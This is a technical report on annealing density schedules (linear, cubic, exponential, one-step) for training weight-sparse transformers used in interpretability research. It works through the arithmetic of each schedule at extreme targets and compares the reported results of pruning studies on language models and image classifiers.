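# Density schedules for training weight-sparse transformers: how fast, how far and from what start

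## What is being annealed, and why not start at the final density?

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model in which most of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are exactly zero. In an ordinary transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from thousands of others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out step by step what a trained network computes, build sparse transformers because fewer connections are easier to trace. They usually start with all the weights and remove most of them as the model trains. They call this "annealing" the density, which is the share of weights that may be nonzero.

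A model's density is the share of its weights that are nonzero. Sparsity is one minus density, so a model at 0.1% density is 99.9% sparse. L0 is the number of nonzero weights. A mask is the pattern of which weights may be nonzero, and two models with the same L0 can have quite different masks. A density schedule sets the allowed density at each training step. It usually has a ramp, in which density falls from its starting value to the target density required of the finished model, and then a hold phase for the rest of training. Some schedules also have a dense phase, a stretch at or near full density before the ramp or early in it.

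Capability here means pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy of the model's next-token predictions on text of the kind it trained on:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word) and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. Lower is better.

### Why anyone wants so few weights

Single neurons in a dense network tend to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a dense model fits the computations of a much larger and sparser network into too few neurons, so that concepts overlap. Some of the weights would then be interference, a by-product of the overlap with no function of their own. One blunt remedy is to force most weights to zero, so that each neuron has few connections and little room to spread one concept over many others. The interpretability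 researcher Leo Gao, in his post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this a very straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights, but concedes that the resulting models are very expensive to train.

Most of the evidence that the remedy works comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI paper and ICML 2026 poster. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code, with about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes these models as having many more neurons than a dense model would need, each with only a few dozen connections.

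A circuit is the set of neurons, channels and connecting weights that suffices for one narrow task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 such tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. In the quotation-mark circuit, two neurons in the first layer detect quotation marks and their kind, and an attention head ten layers later copies the kind to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 edges in total to the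 rest of the network, few enough for a person to go through by hand.

In this report, circuit size is the number of edges in the smallest circuit found that reaches a set loss on the task. Gao and colleagues use a standard task loss of 0.15 and report the geometric mean of circuit size over their tasks. They find each circuit by pruning nodes from the trained model, which is different from pruning weights during training.

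In their central comparison, Gao and colleagues took a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, varied the loss that a circuit had to reach, and looked for the smallest circuit in each model at every setting. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller throughout. Matching the pretraining loss is right because a weak model might have small circuits simply because it does very little. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of the same capability.

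A replication mostly reproduced the result. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple English stories and found smaller circuits in the sparse models than in the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, not edges, so the circuit sizes can't be compared directly with the original ones. Drori's main concern is that a small circuit may misrepresent what the full model does.

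*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) also provides evidence that does not depend on finding circuits. The researchers removed single weights one at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse Python model and 9.6% in a sparse story model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. The two sparse models had densities of about 1% and 2%, well above 0.1%.

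At 2% density, 9.6% of the nonzero weights is only about 0.2% of all positions in the weight matrices, so the dense story model has more weights with a good explanation than its sparse counterpart. Sparsity helps by leaving far fewer weights unexplained. They occupy under 2% of all positions, compared with more than 98% in the dense model.

Researchers target very low densities because of how capability and circuit size change with scale. With the total number of parameters fixed, lowering L0 makes circuits smaller but pretraining loss worse. With L0 fixed, widening the model improves both, as Gao and colleagues found in models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights. Widening a model at fixed L0 lowers its density, so scaling this way leads to very low target densities. It is unclear how far this approach can scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes keeping models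 interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge.

### One training step

The method of Gao and colleagues adds one operation to ordinary training. Each step runs in the following order.

First, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, including those that are zero. A zero weight can have a large gradient. If a layer computes $y = Wx$, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the output $y_i$. $W_{ij}$ itself does not appear in this product, so the gradient shows whether a missing connection would help if it existed. Gao and colleagues also clip the gradient to a root-mean-square of at most 1, which they found essential for stability.

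Second, the AdamW optimizer updates every weight. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, known as moments, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The hats mark a correction for the first steps, when the averages have little history. Gao and colleagues set $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. They also set $\epsilon = 0.1$, which is very large for a constant that normally only prevents division by zero. A weight with a steady gradient of 1 then moves by about $0.91\eta$ per step, while one with a steady gradient of 0.01 moves by only about $0.09\eta$. With the usual tiny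 $\epsilon$, both would move by nearly $\eta$, so the large $\epsilon$ makes gradient size matter much more in determining which missing weights get a strong push.

The third step is the top-k magnitude projection, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the others to zero. The schedule sets $k = d(t)\,n$ for a matrix with $n$ entries at density $d(t)$. Every matrix has the same density. At 0.1%, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix keeps about 4,194 of its 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues make one exception to selection by size. They avoid zeroing an entry if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights, because such neurons tend to die, meaning they stop contributing anything. They report that this protection worsens the loss and has an unclear effect on interpretability, and they are not sure they would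 use it again.

The projection sets weights to zero but does not change the moments. The gradients and moments stay dense throughout training, even when 999 in 1,000 weights are zero.

The models also include a dense table of two-token statistics, which is not annealed. It adds a score for each possible next token given the current one, so the sparse weights need not store common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries, more than the total L0 of the smallest models, so the quoted densities cannot include it.

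### How a zeroed weight comes back

This example uses a matrix with two rows and three columns, and k is 3. The numbers below are invented, and each "update" is the full change that AdamW makes to the weight.

| Weight | Start | Update 1 | Before projection | After projection | Update 2 | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1, column 1 | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
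| row 1, column 2 | −0.40 | +0.01 | −0.39 | −0.39 | +0.01 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| row 1, column 3 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| row 2, column 1 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| row 2, column 2 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |
| row 2, column 3 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Suppose an earlier projection zeroed the weight in row 2, column 1. In the first step AdamW moves it to −0.08, which is smaller in magnitude than the smallest remaining weight, 0.12, so the projection sets it back to zero. In the second step the gradient still points the same way and the update is a little larger, so the weight reaches −0.10. Its neighbour in column 2 has meanwhile shrunk to 0.08, so the projection keeps the first weight and zeroes the neighbour. L0 is still 3, but the mask has changed. A mask in which zeroed weights can return and others drop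 out is called a moving mask.

Once the mask is fixed, the same updates leave the weight in row 2, column 1 at zero, however large its gradient. Its neighbour, now at 0.08, stays in the model even though training is steadily shrinking it.

The method of Gao and colleagues also makes it harder for a removed weight to return, because each projection sets it back to zero. The weight in row 2, column 3 gets a push of 0.01 at every step. If the method stored that progress, the weight would reach 0.09 after nine steps and could replace a kept weight of 0.08. Instead, it starts from zero each time and never gets past 0.01. Gao and colleagues draw this contrast with Top-KAST, an earlier sparse training method that keeps a full set of dense weights in the computer's main memory. In their own method, the moments retain some information about past gradients, but under a steady gradient the resulting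 step cannot exceed the learning rate. A removed weight returns only if a single step makes it larger than the smallest kept weight. As the learning rate decays towards the end of training, this should happen less and less often, and the mask should stabilize without being frozen.

Gradual removal of weights comes from research on compression. *To prune, or not to prune* (Zhu and Gupta, 2017) used it to shrink networks for phones and similar devices. Its target densities ranged from 50% down to 2.5%, so even the sparsest target was 25 times as dense as 0.1%.

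Zhu and Gupta's procedure is a form of gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in many small steps during training. It recomputes the mask at intervals (anything between 100 and 1,000 training steps worked about equally well), and a masked weight gets no updates, so it cannot grow large enough to be restored. Once the network reaches its target density, the mask stays fixed for the hold phase. The network can then only adjust its remaining connections, while Gao and colleagues' model can in principle still exchange one connection for another. This difference matters whenever a result from compression is applied to interpretability.

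### What the schedule decides

A density schedule makes three choices, and a single formula holds them all. Let training begin at density $d_0$ and reach the target $d^*$ at step $\tau$:

$$d(t) = d^* + (d_0 - d^*)\,f(t/\tau) \quad \text{for } t \le \tau, \qquad d(t) = d^* \text{ afterwards}$$

The function $f$ falls from 1 to 0 and sets the shape of the ramp, for example a straight line or a curve that drops fast and then flattens. The end point $\tau$ determines how much training is left for the hold phase. The starting density $d_0$ is 100% in the standard recipe. During a dense phase before the ramp, $f$ stays at 1. In one-step pruning, $f$ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, which takes the density straight from its starting value to the target. For most of their models, Gao and colleagues lowered the density linearly from 100% over the first half of training.

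Setting $d_0 = d^*$ would remove the ramp, but it would require choosing the mask before training has shown which connections are useful. Specifying which 4,194 entries of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix are nonzero takes about 48,000 bits, and the weights at initialization are random, so they carry no information about the task. A projection at the first step would just keep the largest random draws.

If training started at the final density, the moving mask could correct a bad choice later, but the threshold for entering the mask would be high from the start. If the initial weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smallest surviving weight has a magnitude of about $0.67\sigma$ at 50% density and about $3.3\sigma$ at 0.1% density. A weight outside the mask would have to grow from zero past that threshold in one step. A ramp from full density begins with no threshold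 and raises it as the weights learn from the data. This argument rests on how the method works, and the direct evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues report that annealing over a large part of training helps optimization substantially, but also that schedules that fall rapidly over the first few steps reached a similar final test loss.

Every schedule ends at the same L0, so the finished models can differ only in their surviving weights and how well those weights work together. We can judge schedules by final pretraining loss and circuit size. Loss is easier to measure, but Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens improves pretraining loss and generally makes the circuits larger, so a schedule that achieves lower loss may still produce larger circuits. Compression research had no reason to measure circuits, so it provides evidence only about loss.

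## How do linear, cubic and exponential schedules differ on the way to an extreme target?

Researchers commonly lower density along a linear, cubic or exponential curve. All three start at full density and end at the target, and at a target of 50% the choice between them seems to matter little. At a target of 0.1%, the last halving of the number of nonzero weights gets about a hundredth as much time under the linear schedule as under the other two. The percentages below are arithmetic and hold for any model. Researchers' reasons for preferring one curve come almost entirely from work on compression.

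### The formulas

Let $u = t/\tau$ be the fraction of the ramp completed, so that $u$ runs from 0 to 1, and let $d^*$ be the target density as before. Starting from 100% density, the three schedules are:

$$\text{linear:}\quad d(u) = 1 - (1-d^*)\,u$$

$$\text{cubic:}\quad d(u) = d^* + (1-d^*)(1-u)^3$$

$$\text{exponential:}\quad d(u) = (d^*)^u$$

The linear schedule removes the same number of weights at every step. Gao and colleagues use it for their interpretable models, as does some compression work. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) argues that removing weights evenly lets the network adapt to each density before it loses more connections.

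The cubic schedule comes from Zhu and Gupta, who write it as a formula for sparsity. They chose this shape because a network has many redundant connections at first, so training can remove them quickly, and should then remove fewer and fewer at a time as fewer redundant ones remain. They also present it as simpler than an earlier scheme by Narang and colleagues, which raised a magnitude threshold in two linear phases and removed every weight below it. That scheme needs hand-chosen thresholds for each layer, whereas a density schedule sets the thresholds from the number of weights to be kept.

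The exponential schedule removes the same share of the remaining weights at every step. In *Progressive Skeletonization*, De Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020) use it to choose a mask before training. Their method scores each connection by its weight times its gradient, removes the lowest-scoring connections, and recomputes the gradients on the smaller network. The scores are reliable only if the network changes little between rounds, so they wanted each round to remove a small share. With 300 rounds and a target density of 0.1%, each round removes about 2.3% of the remaining weights.

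The linear, cubic and exponential schedules are the same when there is only one pruning step, because each then goes directly from the starting density to the target. De Jorge and colleagues point out that their procedure with one round is identical to SNIP, an older method that prunes once at initialization.

Schedules with the same name can have different formulas. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024) credits Zhu and Gupta for its "cubic" schedule but sets sparsity to the final sparsity times $u^3$. Sparsity therefore rises slowly at the start and quickly at the end, the reverse of Zhu and Gupta's schedule. With a target density of 0.1%, it would go from 0.2% to 0.1% density in the last 0.03% of the ramp, faster than even a linear schedule.

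"Exponential" is ambiguous as well. Azarian and Porikli (2021), in *Cascade Weight Shedding in Deep Neural Networks*, use

$$d(t) = d^* + (1-d^*)\,e^{-t/c}$$

where $c$ is a time constant that the researcher picks. Here only the excess over the target decays exponentially, and the density never quite gets to $d^*$. In one of their runs $c$ was 3 epochs (passes through the training data) out of 35, which leaves a negligible excess. With a slower decay, say $c$ at a fifth of the ramp, a model aiming for 0.1% would still be at 0.77% when the ramp ended and would need a sudden cut to finish. From here on, "exponential" means $(d^*)^u$.

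### The route to 0.1%

With $d^* = 0.001$, the three formulas give these values.

| | Linear | Cubic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density after 10% of the ramp | 90.0% | 72.9% | 50.1% |
| Density after 50% of the ramp | 50.05% | 12.6% | 3.2% |
| Density after 90% of the ramp | 10.1% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Density after 99% of the ramp | 1.10% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Share of the ramp spent below 1% density | 0.90% | 20.8% | 33.3% |
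| Share of the ramp spent going from 0.2% to 0.1% | 0.10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Mean density over the ramp | 50.05% | 25.1% | 14.5% |

The last halving begins when the density is $2d^*$. Putting that into each formula and solving for the part of the ramp that remains gives:

$$\text{linear: } \frac{d^*}{1-d^*} \qquad \text{cubic: } \left(\frac{d^*}{1-d^*}\right)^{1/3} \qquad \text{exponential: } \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/d^*)}$$

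When density falls from 100% to a target of 0.1%, the last halving, from 0.2% to 0.1%, takes 0.1001% of a linear schedule, 10.003% of a cubic one and 10.03% of an exponential one. For a target density $d^*$, the mean density over the schedule is the area under its curve, which is $(1+d^*)/2$ for the linear schedule, $d^* + (1-d^*)/4$ for the cubic and $(1-d^*)/\ln(1/d^*)$ for the exponential. A lower mean density could reduce training compute, but only if the software can exploit the zeros.

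With a ramp of 10,000 steps and again a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the linear schedule removes 419 entries at every step. That is one entry in 10,000 at the first step but 9% of the 4,613 remaining entries at the last, and the final ten steps together remove half of the weights that were left before them. The exponential schedule removes about 2,900 entries at the first step and about 3 at the last. The cubic schedule removes about 1,260 at the first step and has less than one entry in total left to remove over the last 60 steps.

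The cubic and exponential schedules both enter the final tenth of the ramp at 0.2% density, but halfway through it the cubic is already down to 0.11% and the exponential is at 0.14%. The cubic has a short built-in hold phase at the end, which the exponential lacks.

### Absolute and relative removal

The absolute removal rate is the number of weights removed per step as a share of the original matrix. The relative removal rate is the number removed as a share of the weights still present:

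$$\text{absolute: } -d'(u) \qquad\qquad \text{relative: } -\frac{d'(u)}{d(u)}$$

The linear schedule removes weights at a constant absolute rate, so its relative rate (the rate as a fraction of the weights remaining) rises by a factor of $1/d^*$ over the ramp. With a 0.1% density target, the relative rate rises a thousandfold, and the schedule removes 1% of the remaining weights in the first hundredth of the ramp and 91% in the last. The exponential schedule has a constant relative rate of $\ln(1/d^*)$, and for the same target it removes 6.7% of the remaining weights in every hundredth of the ramp.

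With a 0.1% density target, the cubic schedule's relative rate rises and then falls. The first hundredth of the ramp removes 3% of the weights present, and the last removes about 0.1%. The rate peaks 87% of the way through the ramp, at 0.3% density, where one hundredth of the ramp removes nearly 15% of the remaining weights. For any target below one third, the peak comes when the density is exactly three times the target. At higher targets, such as 50%, the relative rate falls throughout. Zhu and Gupta justify the cubic by the number of weights removed at a time, which does fall from start to finish, but the relative rate rises for most of a ramp to 0.1%.

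Pruning always removes the smallest weights, so even a large relative cut does little harm early in the ramp, but this is much less true near the end. If the weights follow a normal distribution, as they usually do at initialization, removing the smaller half removes only 7% of the total squared magnitude, because many of those weights are close to zero. Going from 0.2% to 0.1% density also removes half of the remaining weights, but it removes 44% of the remaining squared magnitude, because the surviving weights are all large and similar in size. Training changes the distribution during a ramp, so the 44% is only illustrative, but it suggests that the relative rate is a better guide to the size of the shock when the density is very low.

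Azarian and Porikli also use a relative rate, the "normalized rate of pruning", but they divide by the excess over the target, $d - d^*$, instead of by $d$. By that measure, the linear schedule's rate is $1/(\tau - t)$, which grows without limit as the ramp ends, and their exponential schedule's rate is constant at $1/c$. They argue that a network tolerates pruning best at the beginning, when it has many redundant weights, and least at the end, when it is leanest. A constant normalized rate follows from that argument if every weight above the target counts as redundant.

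This assumption is doubtful at an extreme target. By this definition, 90% of the weights in a model at 1% density would be redundant on the way to 0.1%, but the model may not be able to spare them. The measure also distinguishes the schedules poorly near the end of the ramp, where the normalized rate grows without bound for any schedule that reaches its target exactly at the end. The cubic schedule's rate is $3/(\tau - t)$, three times the linear schedule's at every moment, even though the cubic schedule removes almost nothing near the end. Dividing the removal rate by the number of weights still present avoids both problems.

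### The same line at different targets

The share of the ramp available for the last halving depends strongly on the target.

| Target density | Linear | Cubic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 48.1% | 30.1% |
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 29.5% | 18.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 21.6% | 15.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

A linear schedule that is gentle at a moderate target is, in relative terms, close to a sudden drop at an extreme one. With a 50% target, density halves once over the whole ramp, and the fraction of remaining weights removed per step only doubles from start to finish. With a 0.1% target, density stays above 1% for the first 99% of the ramp, and the last 1% of the ramp removes nine-tenths of the remaining weights.

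*Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* prunes ResNet-18, an image classifier, linearly between epochs 1 and 200 to a density of 27.1%. The last epoch of that ramp removes 1.3% of the remaining weights. If the target density were 0.1% over the same 199 epochs, the last epoch would remove 83% of the remaining weights. The argument that a linear schedule gives the network time to adapt to each density therefore holds for the first target but not for the second.

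At a target density of 0.1%, the cubic and exponential schedules happen to allow about the same time for the last halving of density. The cubic allows more time at 2.5%, the sparsest target that Zhu and Gupta tried, and the exponential allows more below 0.1%. This is because the cubic's shape is fixed in advance, while the exponential's adjusts to the target. A cubic schedule that worked well in compression is therefore steeper, relative to the weights that remain, when an interpretability researcher reuses it at a lower density.

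Starting below full density changes little at the end of a linear ramp. *FGGP* (Zhu, Bezek and Goksel, 2024) starts some of its cubic schedules from a network that is already 50% sparse. With that start and a target density of 0.1%, the last halving of density would take 0.2% of a linear ramp and 12.6% of a cubic one.

### How often the pruning happens

The curves so far have been smooth. Gao and colleagues come close to a smooth curve because they apply the top-k magnitude projection after every optimizer step. Most compression methods prune at intervals, so the density falls in jumps, and the size of each jump matters more at lower densities.

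To reach 0.1% density with equally spaced pruning events that each remove at most half of the remaining weights, an exponential schedule needs at least 10 events, a cubic one 23 and a linear one 999. If the events are 100 steps apart, the linear ramp must last about 100,000 steps and the cubic about 2,300. Zhu and Gupta found that the interval between events hardly mattered, but they used the cubic schedule and much higher target densities, so their finding may not hold for a linear schedule at 0.1%.

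Spacing pruning events unevenly changes the density curve over time even when the formula stays the same. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), on pruning large language models, applies the cubic formula to the event number and lengthens the gaps between events as training proceeds. By default, it has 32 events in 4,096 optimizer steps. The gap is 8 steps after the first event and 248 after the last, and this final gap serves as a short hold phase with a fixed mask. An event's step number grows roughly with the square of its event number, so the density roughly follows $(1-\sqrt{u})^3$, where $u$ is the fraction of steps completed, and falls much faster at first than an ordinary cubic.

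With a 0.1% target, this spacing would bring the model below 50% density by step 163 and below 1% by step 2,521. The model would then spend about 34% of the ramp below 1%, compared with 19% if the same 32 events were equally spaced. In this respect the stretched cubic nearly matches the exponential. However, the new spacing does not make the individual pruning events any smaller. The largest still removes about 39% of the weights present, and the extra steps only give the model longer to recover from it.

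Azarian and Porikli normally update the target density every 100 batches. In some runs, however, they raise and lower the learning rate in cycles of seven epochs and update the density only in the first two epochs of each cycle, so their exponential schedule becomes five short descents separated by flat stretches.

They also found that a network can lose weights faster than its schedule requires. Their method removes any weight whose magnitude falls below a threshold, even if the schedule does not yet call for it. In ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, removing the first few percent of the weights caused many others to shrink below the threshold within a few epochs. Five epochs into a linear schedule, the actual density was 40 percentage points below the planned density, and its path looked more like an exponential than a line. The effect depended on high momentum in the optimizer and did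 not appear in MobileNetV3, a compact network. Comparisons of schedules for methods with this kind of threshold therefore have to plot the network's actual density.

The top-k projection leaves less room for such a gap because it always keeps k entries, however small. L0 should therefore stay on schedule, although some of the kept weights may contribute very little.

### One budget per matrix or one for the whole model

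A schedule can apply to each matrix separately or to the model as a whole. At each step, Gao and colleagues give every matrix the same density, and Zhu and Gupta do the same for the layers they prune in the image classifier InceptionV3. With a global budget, all weights are ranked together. The model as a whole follows the planned curve, but each matrix follows its own, which depends on how large its weights are compared with the rest.

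An invented example shows how much this matters at low density. Two matrices each have 4.2 million normally distributed weights, and the weights in matrix A are twice as large on average as those in matrix B. If the weights are ranked together by magnitude and only the largest are kept, A keeps 64% of its entries and B keeps 36% at 50% overall density. At 10% overall, A has 19% and B has 0.9%. At 1% overall, B has about 14 entries left, and well before 0.1% it has none. In practice the weights would change during training, but a twofold difference in scale that hardly matters at 50% can remove every entry from a matrix at an extreme target.

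Something similar happens in real transformers at much higher densities. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned OPT-125M, a small language model, with a cubic schedule and compared a global budget with separate budgets. At 30% overall density, ranking all weights by magnitude nearly emptied the matrices that carry values into and out of the attention heads, but left the query and key matrices relatively dense. At 10% density, this global ranking gave a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 54.8 on Wikipedia text, compared with 47.6 for separate budgets. When they instead ranked weights by an estimate of how much removing them would raise the loss, the global budget did slightly better, at 43.8 against 44.5. The problem is therefore comparing raw magnitudes across matrices, and a global budget can work if its scores are comparable across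 them.

Some layers can lose almost all their weights with little harm. Zhu, Bezek and Goksel also pool all layers when pruning, and in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, their method removed nearly all the weights in most filters of the later half without much effect on accuracy. They take this as a sign that the network was deeper than the task required. A transformer's attention matrices are harder to do without, since a head with no value weights has nothing to pass on.

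Leaving some layers dense also matters more at extreme targets. Zhu and Gupta left a few small layers dense in MobileNet because these held only 1.1% of the parameters. This exemption is tolerable at 5%, their lowest density for that network. It would be impossible at a 0.1% target, because the exempt weights alone would be eleven times the number allowed. Gao and colleagues make even their embeddings and biases sparse.

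Their rule against leaving a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights could have a similar effect. At 0.1% density, a matrix with 2,048 columns has about two nonzero entries per row. If the rule protected four in every row, the density could not fall below about 0.2%, so the last halving, from 0.2% to 0.1%, would never happen. The size of the effect depends on how many neurons the rule protects.

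Gao and colleagues planned to reduce density linearly throughout the model, but a bug made the embedding matrices and biases go from dense to sparse within a relatively small number of steps in the middle of training. They kept the bug because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse. Their standard "linear" recipe is therefore linear for the attention and MLP weights but close to one-step pruning for the embeddings.

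## Does the shape of the schedule change the final loss?

Four compression studies compare a cubic ramp with a linear one, and the cubic ramp gave the better model in all four. The gap is negligible in one study and 15 percentage points of accuracy in another. All four start from a trained network, and none goes below 1% density. A cubic ramp gives the network more training close to its target density than a linear ramp of the same length, so its advantage may come from that extra training near the target and not from the shape.

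### Cubic against linear in language models

Jang and colleagues ran the most informative test for transformers. They pruned the pretrained OPT-125M to 30% and 10% density, once with each schedule. Training lasted 4,000 steps, or about 524 million tokens of mixed web text, papers and code. Density fell in 50 evenly spaced prunings over the first 2,000 steps, and the mask stayed fixed for the last 2,000. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) and web text (C4). The last column gives each gap in cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity ratio.

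| Target density | Test text | Linear | Cubic | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | WikiText-2 | 31.64 | 30.77 | 0.028 |
| 30% | C4 | 30.40 | 29.16 | 0.042 |
| 10% | WikiText-2 | 47.51 | 43.84 | 0.080 |
| 10% | C4 | 42.70 | 39.15 | 0.087 |

The cubic schedule caused a larger jump in training loss than the linear one at the start, when it removes weights fastest, but it ended with a lower loss. At 10% density, the difference between the schedules is about as large as the difference between the pruning criteria in the same study. The study's best criterion with the linear schedule scored about the same on WikiText-2 as plain magnitude pruning with separate budgets and the cubic schedule (47.51 against 47.62).

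Jang and colleagues note that the gap between the linear and cubic schedules widens as the target gets sparser. From 30% to 10% density, the gap grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the loss increase caused by pruning. Compared with the dense OPT-125M, which has a perplexity of 27.60 on WikiText-2, pruning to 30% density raises the loss by 0.109 with the cubic schedule and 0.137 with the linear one, which is 26% more. At 10% density the increases are 0.463 and 0.543, a difference of 17%. Two densities are too few to establish a trend either way, and the table has one result per setting with no error bars.

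*Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap when pruning LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to 40% density. The method alternates pruning with fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. It trains only two small matrices per layer and later adds their product to the remaining weights. The cubic schedule gave a perplexity of 7.88 and the linear one 8.04, a gap of 0.02 in loss. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks was 58.06% with the cubic schedule and 57.79% with the linear one.

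That experiment had only five rounds of pruning. The cubic schedule took the model through densities of 71%, 53%, 44%, 40.5% and 40%, and the linear one through 88%, 76%, 64%, 52% and 40%. If the rounds were equally long, three-fifths of the fine-tuning in the cubic run happened below 50% density and only one-fifth in the linear run, so the linear model had less time to adapt to densities near its final one.

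In *Merge, Then Compress* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the choice of schedule hardly mattered. The method shrinks a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. It merges similar sub-networks, splits each merged matrix into a compact low-rank part and a remainder, and gradually prunes whole columns of the remainder. The pruning ramp starts after 400 of the 10,000 training steps and ends 1,600 steps before the last. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, the linear schedule scored 73.83, a quadratic one 73.92 and the cubic 73.98, a spread of 0.15 points that could easily be noise. Li and colleagues report the same order on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. The low-rank part also stays in place throughout, so the model can still use it while the remainder shrinks.

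### One cut against a gradual descent

One-step pruning is the most extreme schedule shape, and it gives the network the longest possible training at the target density. Jang and colleagues compared it with their cubic ramp on LLaMA-2-7B, using the same criterion for choosing weights in both runs. In the one-step run, they removed all the surplus weights before the first training step and trained the remaining weights for 4,000 steps. The ramp run also lasted 4,000 steps, but only 2,000 of them came after the ramp.

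At 30% density, the WikiText-2 perplexities of the single cut and the gradual descent differed by 0.01. At 10%, the single cut had a perplexity of 14.11 and a final training loss of 2.49, while the gradual descent had 11.60 and 2.38. At 1%, perplexity was about 28.35 for the single cut and 19.67 for the gradual descent. Measured as loss on WikiText-2, the gap grows from about 0.001 at 30% density to 0.20 at 10% and 0.37 at 1%.

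The one-step runs had twice as many training steps at the target density and still did worse, so time at low density cannot be the whole explanation. Jang and colleagues attribute the result to the shock of the single cut, which raises the loss sharply before training settles into a worse solution.

Which weights are removed may also matter. The gradual run scores the weights 50 times, each time on a network that has adapted to earlier removals, whereas the one-step run scores them once, on the dense network. Some of the gap at 10% density seems to come from the mask, since SparseGPT, which also prunes in one step, reached 13.41 after the same retraining. That is better than the one-step run's 14.11 but well short of the gradual run's 11.60. Applying the gradual run's final mask to the original model in one cut, then retraining, would separate the effect of the mask from the shock of removing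 many weights at once. If the result matched the gradual run, the benefit of going slowly would lie in finding a better mask.

Huang and colleagues also found that pruning in stages helped. At 30% density, removing the progressive part of their method raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 10.94 to 11.78. That part also enlarges the trainable matrices from round to round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pruning pace. They found that too many rounds made the model worse, because the amount of fine-tuning data was fixed and each cut was followed by too little training.

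Results for image classifiers are more mixed. *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) compared one-step pruning with a cubic ramp on several trained networks, with the same number of epochs for each method. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, one-step pruning did better than the cubic ramp at every density from 30% down to 5%.

| Density of ResNet-50 | One-step accuracy | Cubic accuracy |
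|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| 30% | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 20% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| 10% | 72.8% | 71.9% |
| 5% | 67.1% | 64.7% |

The advantage of one-step pruning grows as the network gets sparser, the opposite of what happened in LLaMA-2-7B. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the cubic ramp was clearly more accurate for ResNet-56 at 1% density (68.2% against 58.0%), but one-step pruning was more accurate for the compact MobileNet at 5% (75.1% against 73.4%).

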